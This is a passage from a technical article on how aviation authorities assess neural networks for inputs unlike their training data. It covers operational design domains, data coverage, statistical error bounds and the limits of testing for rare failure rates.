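# Certifying Neural Networks for Inputs Unlike Their Training Data: Techniques and Their Acceptance by Authorities

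## What certification demands and what counts as acceptance

In certification, a public authority examines a product's design and decides whether people may use it. Manufacturers now want to build neural networks into products that go through certification, such as aircraft, medical devices, road vehicles and industrial machines. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows written instructions, and a network that does well on inputs resembling its examples can do badly on others. Authorities want evidence that the network will not cause harm on those other inputs. Engineers have proposed statistical bounds on a network's error, mathematical proofs about its output, exhaustive checks against a table of right answers, detectors for unfamiliar inputs, monitors that run during operation, and simpler backup functions that take over when the network becomes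 unreliable. Aviation authorities have written the most about this problem, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Approval and means of compliance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. The computer scientist John Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that software gets no certificate of its own and is approved only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. The process starts with a certification basis, the regulations that apply to the new type plus any special conditions the authority adds. The manufacturer (the applicant) then proposes a means of compliance, a method of showing that the design satisfies those requirements.

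The regulations mostly state required results. Section 25.1309 of the US rules for large aeroplanes, for instance, requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The applicant decides how to show this. So that applicants don't have to start from scratch, authorities publish methods they already consider adequate, the FAA in advisory circulars and EASA in its acceptable means of compliance. The relevant documents for software are the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both authorities describe their method as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". In Europe, an applicant who uses another method has to meet the same requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for that particular product.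 An applicant can therefore still use a technique that appears in no published document, but has to convince the authority that it is adequate.

### Severity, probability and assurance level

Authorities require more evidence when a failure could be more severe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that explains section 25.1309, divides failure conditions into five classes, each with a tolerable probability. The assurance levels for airborne software, from A to E, follow the same classes.

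| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
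| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ each. Rushby derives the same number from fleet hours. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours, and if none of a hundred catastrophic conditions is to occur in that time, each may have a rate of about 10⁻⁹. Fleets now include thousands of aircraft that fly more and last longer,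 but the FAA has kept the number because the safety record under it has been acceptable. The number is a convention with a reasonable basis, and the FAA does not treat meeting it as sufficient. An applicant whose analysis shows 10⁻⁹ has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The FAA also applies the number only to "statistically controllable" contributors, such as a pump or a relay that breaks at a rate engineers can measure. It distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, which includes any mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but do not count as failures. A faulty line of code produces the same wrong result in every copy of the program each time the triggering input arrives. Because it does not wear out, the kind of failure rate used for pumps describes it poorly. Testing could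 not confirm the figure in any case, because a billion hours of operation is about 114,000 years.

For this reason conventional software gets no failure probability. Engineers can find errors in simple systems by testing everything. For systems too complex for that, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that errors have been found and corrected. An item's assurance level determines how much of this work it needs. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). In its predecessor, DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 objectives at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. Levels A and B differ by one objective and by how much checking they require from people outside the development team, although their tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

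Rushby calls this a conundrum. The severity of a failure sets a rate, while the evidence for software concerns correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. He takes an answer from Littlewood, Strigini and others, who ask how probable it is that a program is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program never fails, so

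P(failure) = P(failure, given that the program is imperfect) × P(the program is imperfect).

More checking lowers the second factor and therefore the product, but that factor is a judgement that nobody measures. The safety record is better support. Rushby could write in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error (the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading, came in 2018 and 2019). He credits this partly to things outside the standard, such as the industry's safety culture and the slow pace at which aircraft designs change. The record is therefore weak evidence about a new kind of design.

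### Tracing code to requirements

Much of development assurance consists of tracing. Engineers break a requirement on the aircraft down into requirements on a system, then on its software, then on small parts of that software, and finally into code. At each step they record which item comes from which. If a fuel system must keep the tanks balanced, a reviewer can trace that requirement down to the lines of code that open a valve, and trace those lines back to the requirement. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, treats traceability as a separate topic under both development and verification, and lists "trace data" among the records a project keeps.

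Testing depends on the same chain. At level A, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that every condition in every branching decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure the coverage on the code. Rushby notes that, besides exercising the program, this forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement explains, which might otherwise do something unintended in unforeseen circumstances.

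That last effect matters for unfamiliar inputs. Nobody tests a fuel controller at every combination of tank levels, but it has a finite number of branches, each with a stated reason, and an engineer can work out from the code what it will do at untested levels. The requirement may still be wrong, and according to Rushby, most software errors originate in the requirements.

### What changes when a machine learns the design

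A neural network has no such branches to read. It computes an output f(x; w) from an input x, such as the pixels of a camera image, and a list of numbers w, its weights. It does this in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the answer on. A small network has hundreds or thousands of weights, and a large one has billions.

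Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In supervised learning, which EASA describes in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024), developers collect inputs xᵢ with the right answers yᵢ. A cost function L measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the average cost small:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

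The developers then test the network on labelled examples kept out of training. If those examples come from the same source as the training data, the test score estimates how well the network will do on new inputs from that source. The training distribution is the probability distribution that represents this source.

The sum in the formula has a term for each example and none for an input unlike all of them. Many different settings of the weights fit the training examples nearly equally well and get nearly the same test score, but they can give very different outputs on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. Suppose all the test images show clear daylight and a network finds the runway in 99.9% of them. It may still put the runway in the wrong place in an image of the same runway under snow, because neither the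 training nor the test has restricted its answer there. More test images of clear daylight would not help.

Tracing would be the usual remedy, but it doesn't work well for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a rotorcraft conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, identifies several points where it fails. The intended behaviour comes from training data instead of written "shall" statements, since nobody can specify a runway pixel by pixel. No individual weight has a meaning that a reviewer could connect to a requirement. Coverage measurements can't be used to distinguish good tests from poor ones, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test case can reach 100%.

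Engineers can trace and test the code that carries out a network's multiplications and additions under DO-178C, like any other software, but they cannot trace the weights to requirements in the same way. A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so its wrong answers resemble design errors more than hardware failures. Unlike conventional code, however, it has a measured error rate. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA expects applicants to use the performance figures to estimate conservatively how often the component will fail. EASA adds in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more study. This approach brings probability, which authorities had kept out of software assessment, into the assessment of learned components, but only for inputs like the training data.

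SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's standards, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its first report gave the industry's agreed account of the gap. SAE International published it on 30 April 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 and subtitled "Statement of Concerns". The European edition is EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*, or ER-022. The committee reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and systems to establish how and why they "cannot be reliably used" for machine learning, and listed what a new means of compliance would have to address.

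Besides the loss of tracing, the list as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues includes gaps in the training data, which can lead to unintended behaviour, and the difficulty of predicting or detecting such behaviour with conventional methods. They read the conclusion as saying that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. That still leaves it a large part of the work. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later set of slides on the standard the committee was drafting in response, contrasts a conventional design, which people make for other people to read and audit, with a learned one, which people cannot directly understand and which does not trace directly to functional needs.

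EASA's response is learning assurance, its term for the planned activities that give confidence in a model built from data. These activities focus on the quality and coverage of the data, the training process, and tests of the finished model on unseen data, more than on lines of code. Several techniques for unfamiliar inputs get what official standing they have from this framework.

### Four steps of acceptance

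"Accepted" can refer to quite different levels of standing. This section distinguishes four, from the firmest to the weakest.

1. An authority accepts the technique in a rule or a published means of compliance.
2. An authority has accepted it in a single project.
3. An authority's guidance, or a draft standard, names it as a possible means.
4. It has no recognised standing, whatever its scientific merit.

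DO-178C is at step 1 for conventional software. Any applicant may use it and know beforehand what the authority will ask for.

Step 2 rests on documents that an authority and one applicant agree on. The FAA calls them issue papers, while EASA uses special conditions and certification review items. Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose this function because little could go wrong, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice and the assurance level is D. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed to a means of compliance for that function. The case shows that a network can pass, but it does not entitle the next applicant to the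 same treatment, least of all for a function that could cause a crash.

EASA's concept paper is the main source for step 3. Its 283 pages set out objectives, many with an "anticipated" means of compliance, but it is not binding. EASA states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it carries no warranty of approval, though the agency may refer to it in individual projects. For images and other complex inputs outside a component's operational design domain (the stated conditions under which it is designed to work), EASA writes that an OOD discriminator, a function that flags unfamiliar inputs, "could be envisaged". This makes the discriminator a candidate technique, but the passage does not specify how well it must perform.

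A technique can gain acceptance over time. Before the FAA recognised DO-178C, it used project-specific issue papers to clarify its expectations, according to its 2013 circular, since cancelled. The standard now has a supplement for formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, and EASA recognises that supplement. But authorities accept a technique for a particular use. Formal methods are at step 1 for conventional software, which does not settle how far an authority would accept a proof about a network's weights.

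When engineers say that authorities do not accept a technique, they usually mean that it is at step 3 or 4. Recorded refusals are rare. The FAA advises applicants to seek early agreement on their means of compliance, so applicants probably change or withdraw a proposal that meets resistance before anyone writes a formal finding against it. Authorities sometimes exclude a whole class of uses, as EASA currently does with learned components at levels A and B, but such an exclusion limits how much harm a component could cause, whatever technique the applicant uses.

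## Outside the training data and outside the approved conditions

An input may be unlike anything in a network's training data, or it may arise under conditions for which no authority has approved the network. Often both are true, as when neither the training images nor the approved conditions include snow-covered runways. But an image can also be taken under approved conditions and still be unlike the training data. A monitor that checks only the conditions will let that image through, although the network has no sound basis for interpreting it.

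### Distributions, shifts and domains

The training distribution is P(x, y), where x is an input and y its right answer. It factors into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), which answer goes with it. The support of P(x) is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Anything outside the support is OOD, but the support alone makes a poor test. If a camera's noise follows a bell curve, for example, every possible image has at least a tiny positive density, so the support includes all of them. The definition of OOD therefore uses the phrase "never or almost never", and somebody has to decide how rare an input must be to count as OOD.

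The training set is a finite sample from P, so it can miss inputs that P contains. Suppose low sun glares off a wet runway in one approach in 10,000. The chance that a training set of 10,000 independent approaches includes no such glare is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The glare is still a legitimate input, and the aircraft has to cope with it. A fleet making 1,000 landings a day will encounter it about once every ten days.

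A shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, so the term applies to a stream of inputs, not a single one. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a network errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 2% of dusk images. If 1% of the test images show dusk, its average error is about 0.12%. If an airline then flies half its approaches at dusk, the average rises to 1.05%, almost nine times as high. A check that examines one image at a time would not detect this shift, because every dusk image resembles images from training.

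A new class is a kind of object for which the network has no correct output. A network that sorts aircraft into aeroplanes and helicopters must put a hot-air balloon into one of those groups, unless its developers gave it a way to decline. In concept shift, P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, changes. If a network reports which runways are usable and an airport closes one, the image may look the same as it did the day before, but the correct answer is different.

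Operational domains (ODs) and operational design domains (ODDs) are written statements of operating conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) traces the ODD to automated driving, proposes it for AI systems generally, and observes that most audits of algorithms ignore the operating envelope. EASA uses an OD to state the conditions for the whole system and an ODD to refine them for the AI/ML constituent, which is the network together with the ordinary processing around it. The ODD must be detailed enough to guide the choice of training data. Aviation has long recorded the kind of conditions found in an OD, though less formally than EASA thinks learned systems need.

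The OD of a landing aid might permit daylight approaches in visibility above five kilometres. The aid's ODD would add the distance to the runway, the camera's angle and the brightness of the image. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on another, as permitted airspeed depends on altitude, and EASA expects the OD to record such dependencies. How often a condition occurs does not affect whether it is inside the ODD.

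### Four combinations

Checking whether an input is within the ODD is different from checking whether it resembles the training data. For example, a runway-finding network's ODD might allow daylight approaches below 3,000 feet, while its developers also collected images up to 4,000 feet to leave a margin. An image from 3,500 feet would then be outside the ODD but within the altitude range of the collected images. Some engineers come close to treating the two checks as one. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, discusses a German specification under which an ODD helps developers detect when an AI system has left its expected conditions. The paper likens this to data drift, a gradual change in incoming data that data scientists already monitor, and concludes that detecting inputs that differ from the ODD's boundaries and the training data is feasible.

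| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Clear midday approach at 2,000 feet | Midday approach at 2,000 feet over a new solar farm that looks like a long bright strip |
| Outside the ODD | Clear midday approach at 3,500 feet | Snowy night approach at 3,500 feet |

An altimeter can show that both approaches at 3,500 feet are outside the approved altitude. At midday the network would probably find the runway from there, but nobody has approved it to do so, and other parts of the aircraft may rely on the limit. The solar farm passes every check of altitude and daylight. An OOD detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is, might flag the solar farm but would not be expected to flag the midday image from 3,500 feet.

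The developers could make the ODD match their data more closely by raising its ceiling to 4,000 feet, which would bring the midday approach at 3,500 feet inside the ODD. This would not solve the problem of the solar farm, because an ODD lists a limited number of conditions, far fewer than the system could encounter.

### A traffic cone and a tank detector

Real errors are harder to classify. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes one from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. A network designed to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included R66-type helicopters, whose rotors rest on a part shaped much like a cone. The evidence is a single screenshot from an internal demonstration, which shows that the error can happen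 but not how often.

The cone is not strictly a new class, since the right answer was "no aircraft here", which a detector can give. It was OOD if the training images showed only aircraft against the sky. If they included airport aprons with cones on them, the network made a mistake on a familiar kind of input. Whether the cone was inside the ODD similarly depends on how the ODD is defined. An ODD limited to cruising flight excludes cones on the ground, while one that covers taxiing includes them by default, because nobody lists every object that may stand on an airfield. The resemblance that misled the network could also mislead an OOD detector that relies on the same features.

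Cima and colleagues also cite a well-known story, which they call folklore, about a network that was supposed to detect tanks and had learned to tell the time of day. In the story, the pictures with tanks come from one time of day and the pictures without tanks from another. As history it is worth little, but it makes a good test of the definitions. Cima and colleagues point out that the data should be spread evenly over the combinations

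{time of day} × {presence of a tank}.

The pictures in the story cover only two of the four combinations of time of day and tank or empty field. Each parameter looks fine by itself, since both times of day occur and so do both tanks and empty fields. Test pictures from the same source have the same gap, so the network gets an excellent score. A tank at the "wrong" time of day is inside any ODD that permits both times, but it is out of distribution because the source never produced that combination. To find the gap, engineers would have to include the object to be detected among the parameters, and a list of light and weather conditions leaves it out.

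Cima and colleagues rank an incomplete specification of the operating conditions among the most common pitfalls in real applications. They suggest using explainability methods, which indicate the parts of an image that influenced an output, to look for such errors during development. Like ordinary tests, these methods can provide evidence of a mismatch between the data and the operating conditions but can't prove there is none.

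### How engineers build an ODD

EASA leaves much of the method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a gap between EASA's high-level objectives and its limited guidance on how to define the OD and the ODD and keep them traceable to each other and to the network.

The most direct way to define an operational design domain (ODD) is to list parameters and give each a range. Car engineers usually start from scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a junction. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data instead. It proposes dimensions along which engineers can state an ODD's parameters explicitly, and it sorts the data that a learned component can encounter into categories. This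 suits aviation well where the inputs are physical quantities, because if a network receives only altitude, speed and temperature, ranges for those quantities bound its inputs directly.

Altitude and weather describe the scene but leave most of a camera image unspecified, so Cima and colleagues add parameters for the image itself. Brightness is the average intensity of the pixels, contrast is the standard deviation of their grey values, and entropy measures how irregular those values are, which indicates texture. The engineers work out how each parameter varies in operation, which range is acceptable, how often each value should occur and how the parameter affects the network. Then they check that the training and test data follow the same pattern.

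Cima and colleagues warn against relying on correcting every image to a standard brightness to keep this parameter within its range. A very dark image still contains less information after brightening than one taken in good light, so the correction only moves the problem to a parameter that perhaps nobody is tracking.

Engineers can also derive the ODD from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) does this with kernels. A kernel is a function that is high at a recorded point and falls off around it, like a small hill. In the simplest version of the idea, one adds up the hills around all n recorded conditions zᵢ and keeps the region where the sum is high enough:

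ODD = { z : Σ k(z, zᵢ) ≥ τ }.

Such a region can follow the shape of the data. If an aircraft flies fast only at high altitude, separate ranges for speed and altitude would still admit fast flight near the ground, while the kernel region excludes it. The result depends on the width of the kernels and the threshold τ. Wide kernels cover gaps where nobody collected data, and narrow ones split the domain into disconnected pieces. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* presents the derived ODD as evidence for certification and as a monitor that can warn before a system leaves its limits.

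An ODD made this way covers only the conditions the developers recorded, and the aircraft may meet others. If they never flew in haze, the ODD would exclude haze, and a monitor based on it would correctly raise an alarm in haze. But the operator may need the system to work in haze, and the developers can't learn that from the data. They still have to compare this ODD with an OD that someone wrote from knowledge of the operation.

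### How they show that the data cover it

Once an ODD is defined, the applicant has to show that the data cover it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) cites two relevant objectives in EASA's concept paper, DM-08 (data management) and LM-16 (learning process). It says EASA's guidelines "mandate" representative data, complete verification across all operating dimensions, and evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps, although the guidelines are not binding. To measure completeness, EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into hypercubes, cells that each combine one interval from every parameter. Engineers can then count the examples in each cell and check how stable the network is there.

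The number of cells grows very fast. Ten parameters with five intervals each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells.

A million images can fill at most 10.2% of the cells. If each image were equally likely to fall into any cell, the developers would need about 163 million images on average to get at least one in every cell. With ten intervals per parameter, the number of cells rises to ten billion. Engineers can remove impossible cells, such as those that combine bright sunlight with the sun below the horizon, if they can justify each exclusion.

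They can also settle for less than full coverage by covering every pair of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of intervals, for a total of only 1,125 combinations. This would expose the gap in the tank pictures if the presence of a tank was one of the parameters, but it would miss a problem that arises only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, wet asphalt and a short runway.

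If a cell is covered, the data include at least one image with those ten values, within the width of the intervals. This rules out the most obvious gaps in the data, but it's weak evidence about the network's performance. Even to show with 95% confidence that the error rate within a cell is below 1%, the developers would need to test the network on about 300 independent images from that cell with no errors. Doing this for every cell would take about 2.9 billion images.

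It is also weak evidence about the images themselves. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the cell fixes only ten summary values, so the ordinary approach at 2,000 feet and the one over the solar farm can fall into the same cell. The general rule, given by Cima and colleagues, is that if a set of images follows the right distribution, so do the parameters that an operation π extracts from them, but the converse does not hold. Coverage analysis can therefore prove that a data set is deficient when the parameters are distributed wrongly, but it cannot detect deficiencies in the information that π discards. A richer list of parameters discards less information but increases the number of cells.

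### What EASA expects when an input falls outside

EASA accepts that some inputs will fall outside the stated domains whatever the applicant does, for instance because a sensor fails or the conditions of operation change. Its concept paper deals with this in an anticipated means of compliance for the safety assessment, numbered MOC-SA-01-3. EASA expects one or more of these measures to be necessary:

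- monitoring that detects when input data are outside the component's ODD or the system's OD;
- functions that let the component continue to deliver its intended behaviour when input data are outside the ODD;
- functions that let the system ensure safe operation when input data are outside the OD.

The landing aid best illustrates the difference between the last two. On a permitted daylight approach, the sun may shine straight into the camera and make the image brighter than the ODD allows. The flight is still inside the OD, so the crew can expect guidance, and the component has to provide it without relying on the network, perhaps through a conventional algorithm. If fog cuts visibility below the five-kilometre minimum, the flight has left the OD. EASA states that the intended function "cannot be fulfilled" in that situation and expects monitoring combined with alerts and procedures that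 keep the operation safe.

EASA considers it relatively simple to monitor the ODD's boundaries for a few numerical inputs. It expects much more difficulty with images and language, so it suggests using an OOD discriminator, which measures how unfamiliar an input is, to detect departures from the stated conditions. This works when inputs outside the ODD also look different from the training data, as a snowy night does. It fails for the midday image taken at 3,500 feet. An applicant who proposes a discriminator as an ODD monitor would have to show that the relevant departures are visible in the image, or monitor them with other instruments.

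The solar farm fits none of the three measures because it lies inside both domains. EASA writes that within the ODD the component "will make predictions with the expected level of performance". This is reasonable as a statement about averages, but the network can still fail on a single unfamiliar image. EASA addresses that risk elsewhere, under epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to missing knowledge), which includes cases where the training data do not adequately cover the ODD or the ODD is incompletely defined. EASA assigns these cases to learning assurance, so developers should remove them before approval by adding data or refining the ODD. Some will probably remain, because a covered cell guarantees so little.

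EASA has since published two drafts that may change this guidance. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains what EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. This draft extends the guidance to operations with no human user, where the response to leaving the OD cannot include alerting a pilot.

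Both drafts appear to keep the underlying concepts. A flight-school training head quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the operational domain among the main subjects of the 2025 notice. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that Proposed Issue 03 keeps the OD and the ODD and describes them as a "proxy" for the traceability that learned components lack. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) still described AI assurance as evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". EASA's summary of the notice and its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 do not mention the three measures, so whether either draft keeps them is unconfirmed. Issue 02 therefore remains the text to cite for MOC-SA-01-3.

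## Statistical error bounds and the assumption beneath them

Developers usually begin the case for a network with its score on test data, but a test set is finite, so a good score may be partly luck. A generalisation bound is a statistical limit on how much worse a network does on new inputs than on the examples the developers used. Developers can use this bound to state an error rate for operation, but only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as those examples.

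### From a test score to a limit

The argument has two premises: that the test examples are independent draws from the distribution the network will meet in operation, and that its error on them is low. It follows, with high confidence, that its error in operation is low too:

operational error ≤ measured error + gap.

Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded quantities, gives an explicit gap. Count each of n test examples as 0 if the network gets it right and 1 if it gets it wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test examples,

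operational error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.012, so a measured error of 0.1% supports a claim that the true error is at most about 1.3%. Because n is under a square root, making the gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many images. The formula does not depend on how the network works or how large it is.

The developers must finalize the network before they look at the test results. If they pick the best of 1,000 finished networks using the same 10,000 images, its score may be due to luck, and the gap must grow to 0.022 to cover all the candidates. If they also adjust networks in response to the results, even this correction fails. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless the developers control the process carefully.

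### Why bounds based on complexity are loose

Other bounds start from the error on the training data, which saves the developers from collecting a large test set. This is harder, because the training algorithm chose the weights to do well on exactly those examples. The bound therefore has to hold for every function the network could have become, and the gap grows with the richness of that family. The classic measure of richness is the VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. EASA gives this version of the bound for n training examples:

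gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

With ten million training images and d = 1,000, the gap is about 0.03. With d = 1,000,000, which is not much for a modern image network, it is about 0.55, worse than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss between two classes. At that d, reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. The bound is very loose for a network that has learned something useful because it must also hold for one that has only memorised its training set. Large networks can often do this even when the labels are random.

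EASA concludes that for large models these bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It allows for sharper bounds in future and mentions compressing the network as one way to get them. Until then, applicants can use bounds from the testing phase, such as Hoeffding's, but these require a large extra test set.

EASA also commissioned a two-year research project on the question from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project's final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), describes tests of several bounds on small models and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. For moderately sized networks, the bounds were precise enough to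 give some confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but for deep networks they were "inconclusive". *MLEAP* also warns applicants that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better value may do worse on new data.

### Zero failures and one in a billion

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when errors are very rare, because it allows for as much random variation as a network that errs half the time would show. If a test produces no failures at all, a simpler calculation gives a much tighter limit. A network with failure probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

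p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. If n trials produce no events, the rule sets the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate at 3/n. It holds for n above about 30. By the same rule, 300 error-free images are enough to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

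The same calculation works for hours instead of trials. To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, an applicant would need about three billion hours without a failure. The table applies the rule to the tolerable rate for each assurance level, assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Assurance level | Tolerable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
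|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Testing alone can plausibly support the rates for levels D and C, but it can't support those for B and A. EASA currently excludes learned components from levels B and A, but the reasons it gives are limited operational experience and the lack of means of compliance for some of the harder objectives.

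The general argument is older than the current interest in neural networks. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made it for all software, working at NASA. In their model a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with the same probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵗᵖ.

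If a program reads its inputs ten times a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, its probability of failure per input, p, must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, engineers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

One of two shortcuts Butler and Finelli also examined is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a network on its mistakes and extrapolating the improvement would have the same problem.

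The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. For a program that receives one input an hour, with a test that takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 32 years. With one input a day, it drops to 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought this irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second, and pointed out that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than running the program. Faster testing looks more promising for a network that gives advice a few times per flight, since many computers could share the work. But the inputs would have to come from a simulator or a stock of recordings, and the resulting limit would apply to the distribution of those inputs, which may differ from what the aircraft meets.

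Specialists in software reliability mostly agree. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

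### Independent draws from the right distribution

All these calculations depend on how the developers obtained the test examples. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares the testing of computer vision with life testing in hardware, in which engineers run a sample of products under load until they fail. A critical assumption in life testing is that the sample is random, or nearly so. A pump manufacturer can take pumps at random from the production line, but developers can't draw a random sample of next year's landing approaches because nobody has a list of them.

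Test samples can easily fail to be independent. Suppose developers record 60 approaches, take 500 video frames from each and find no errors in the 30,000 frames. The 3/n rule seems to give an upper bound of 0.01% on the error rate. But frames from the same approach share the runway, the light and the weather, so the network may get all of them right or all of them wrong together. In that case the developers effectively have only 60 trials, and the upper bound is 5%.

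EASA expects applicants to verify that their data are independent and follow the right distribution, but Galibert and colleagues found this hard to do. Judging representativeness objectively requires knowing the true extent and frequency of everything the system will encounter, and applicants lack that information. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and every method still needed careful analysis by an expert.

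They also describe a conflict between teaching the network rare cases and keeping the data set representative. Developers have to include extra examples of snow, for instance, so that the network learns to handle it, but the data set then no longer shows how often it snows. Developers can correct the measured error by giving those examples less weight, provided they know how rare snow is. They can't do this for conditions that nobody thought of, because the data set has no examples of them.

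The effect of such missing conditions is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share q of the inputs in operation is OOD and that the network's error on the rest is e. Its error u on the OOD inputs is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. Then

total error = (1 − q)e + qu ≤ (1 − q)e + q.

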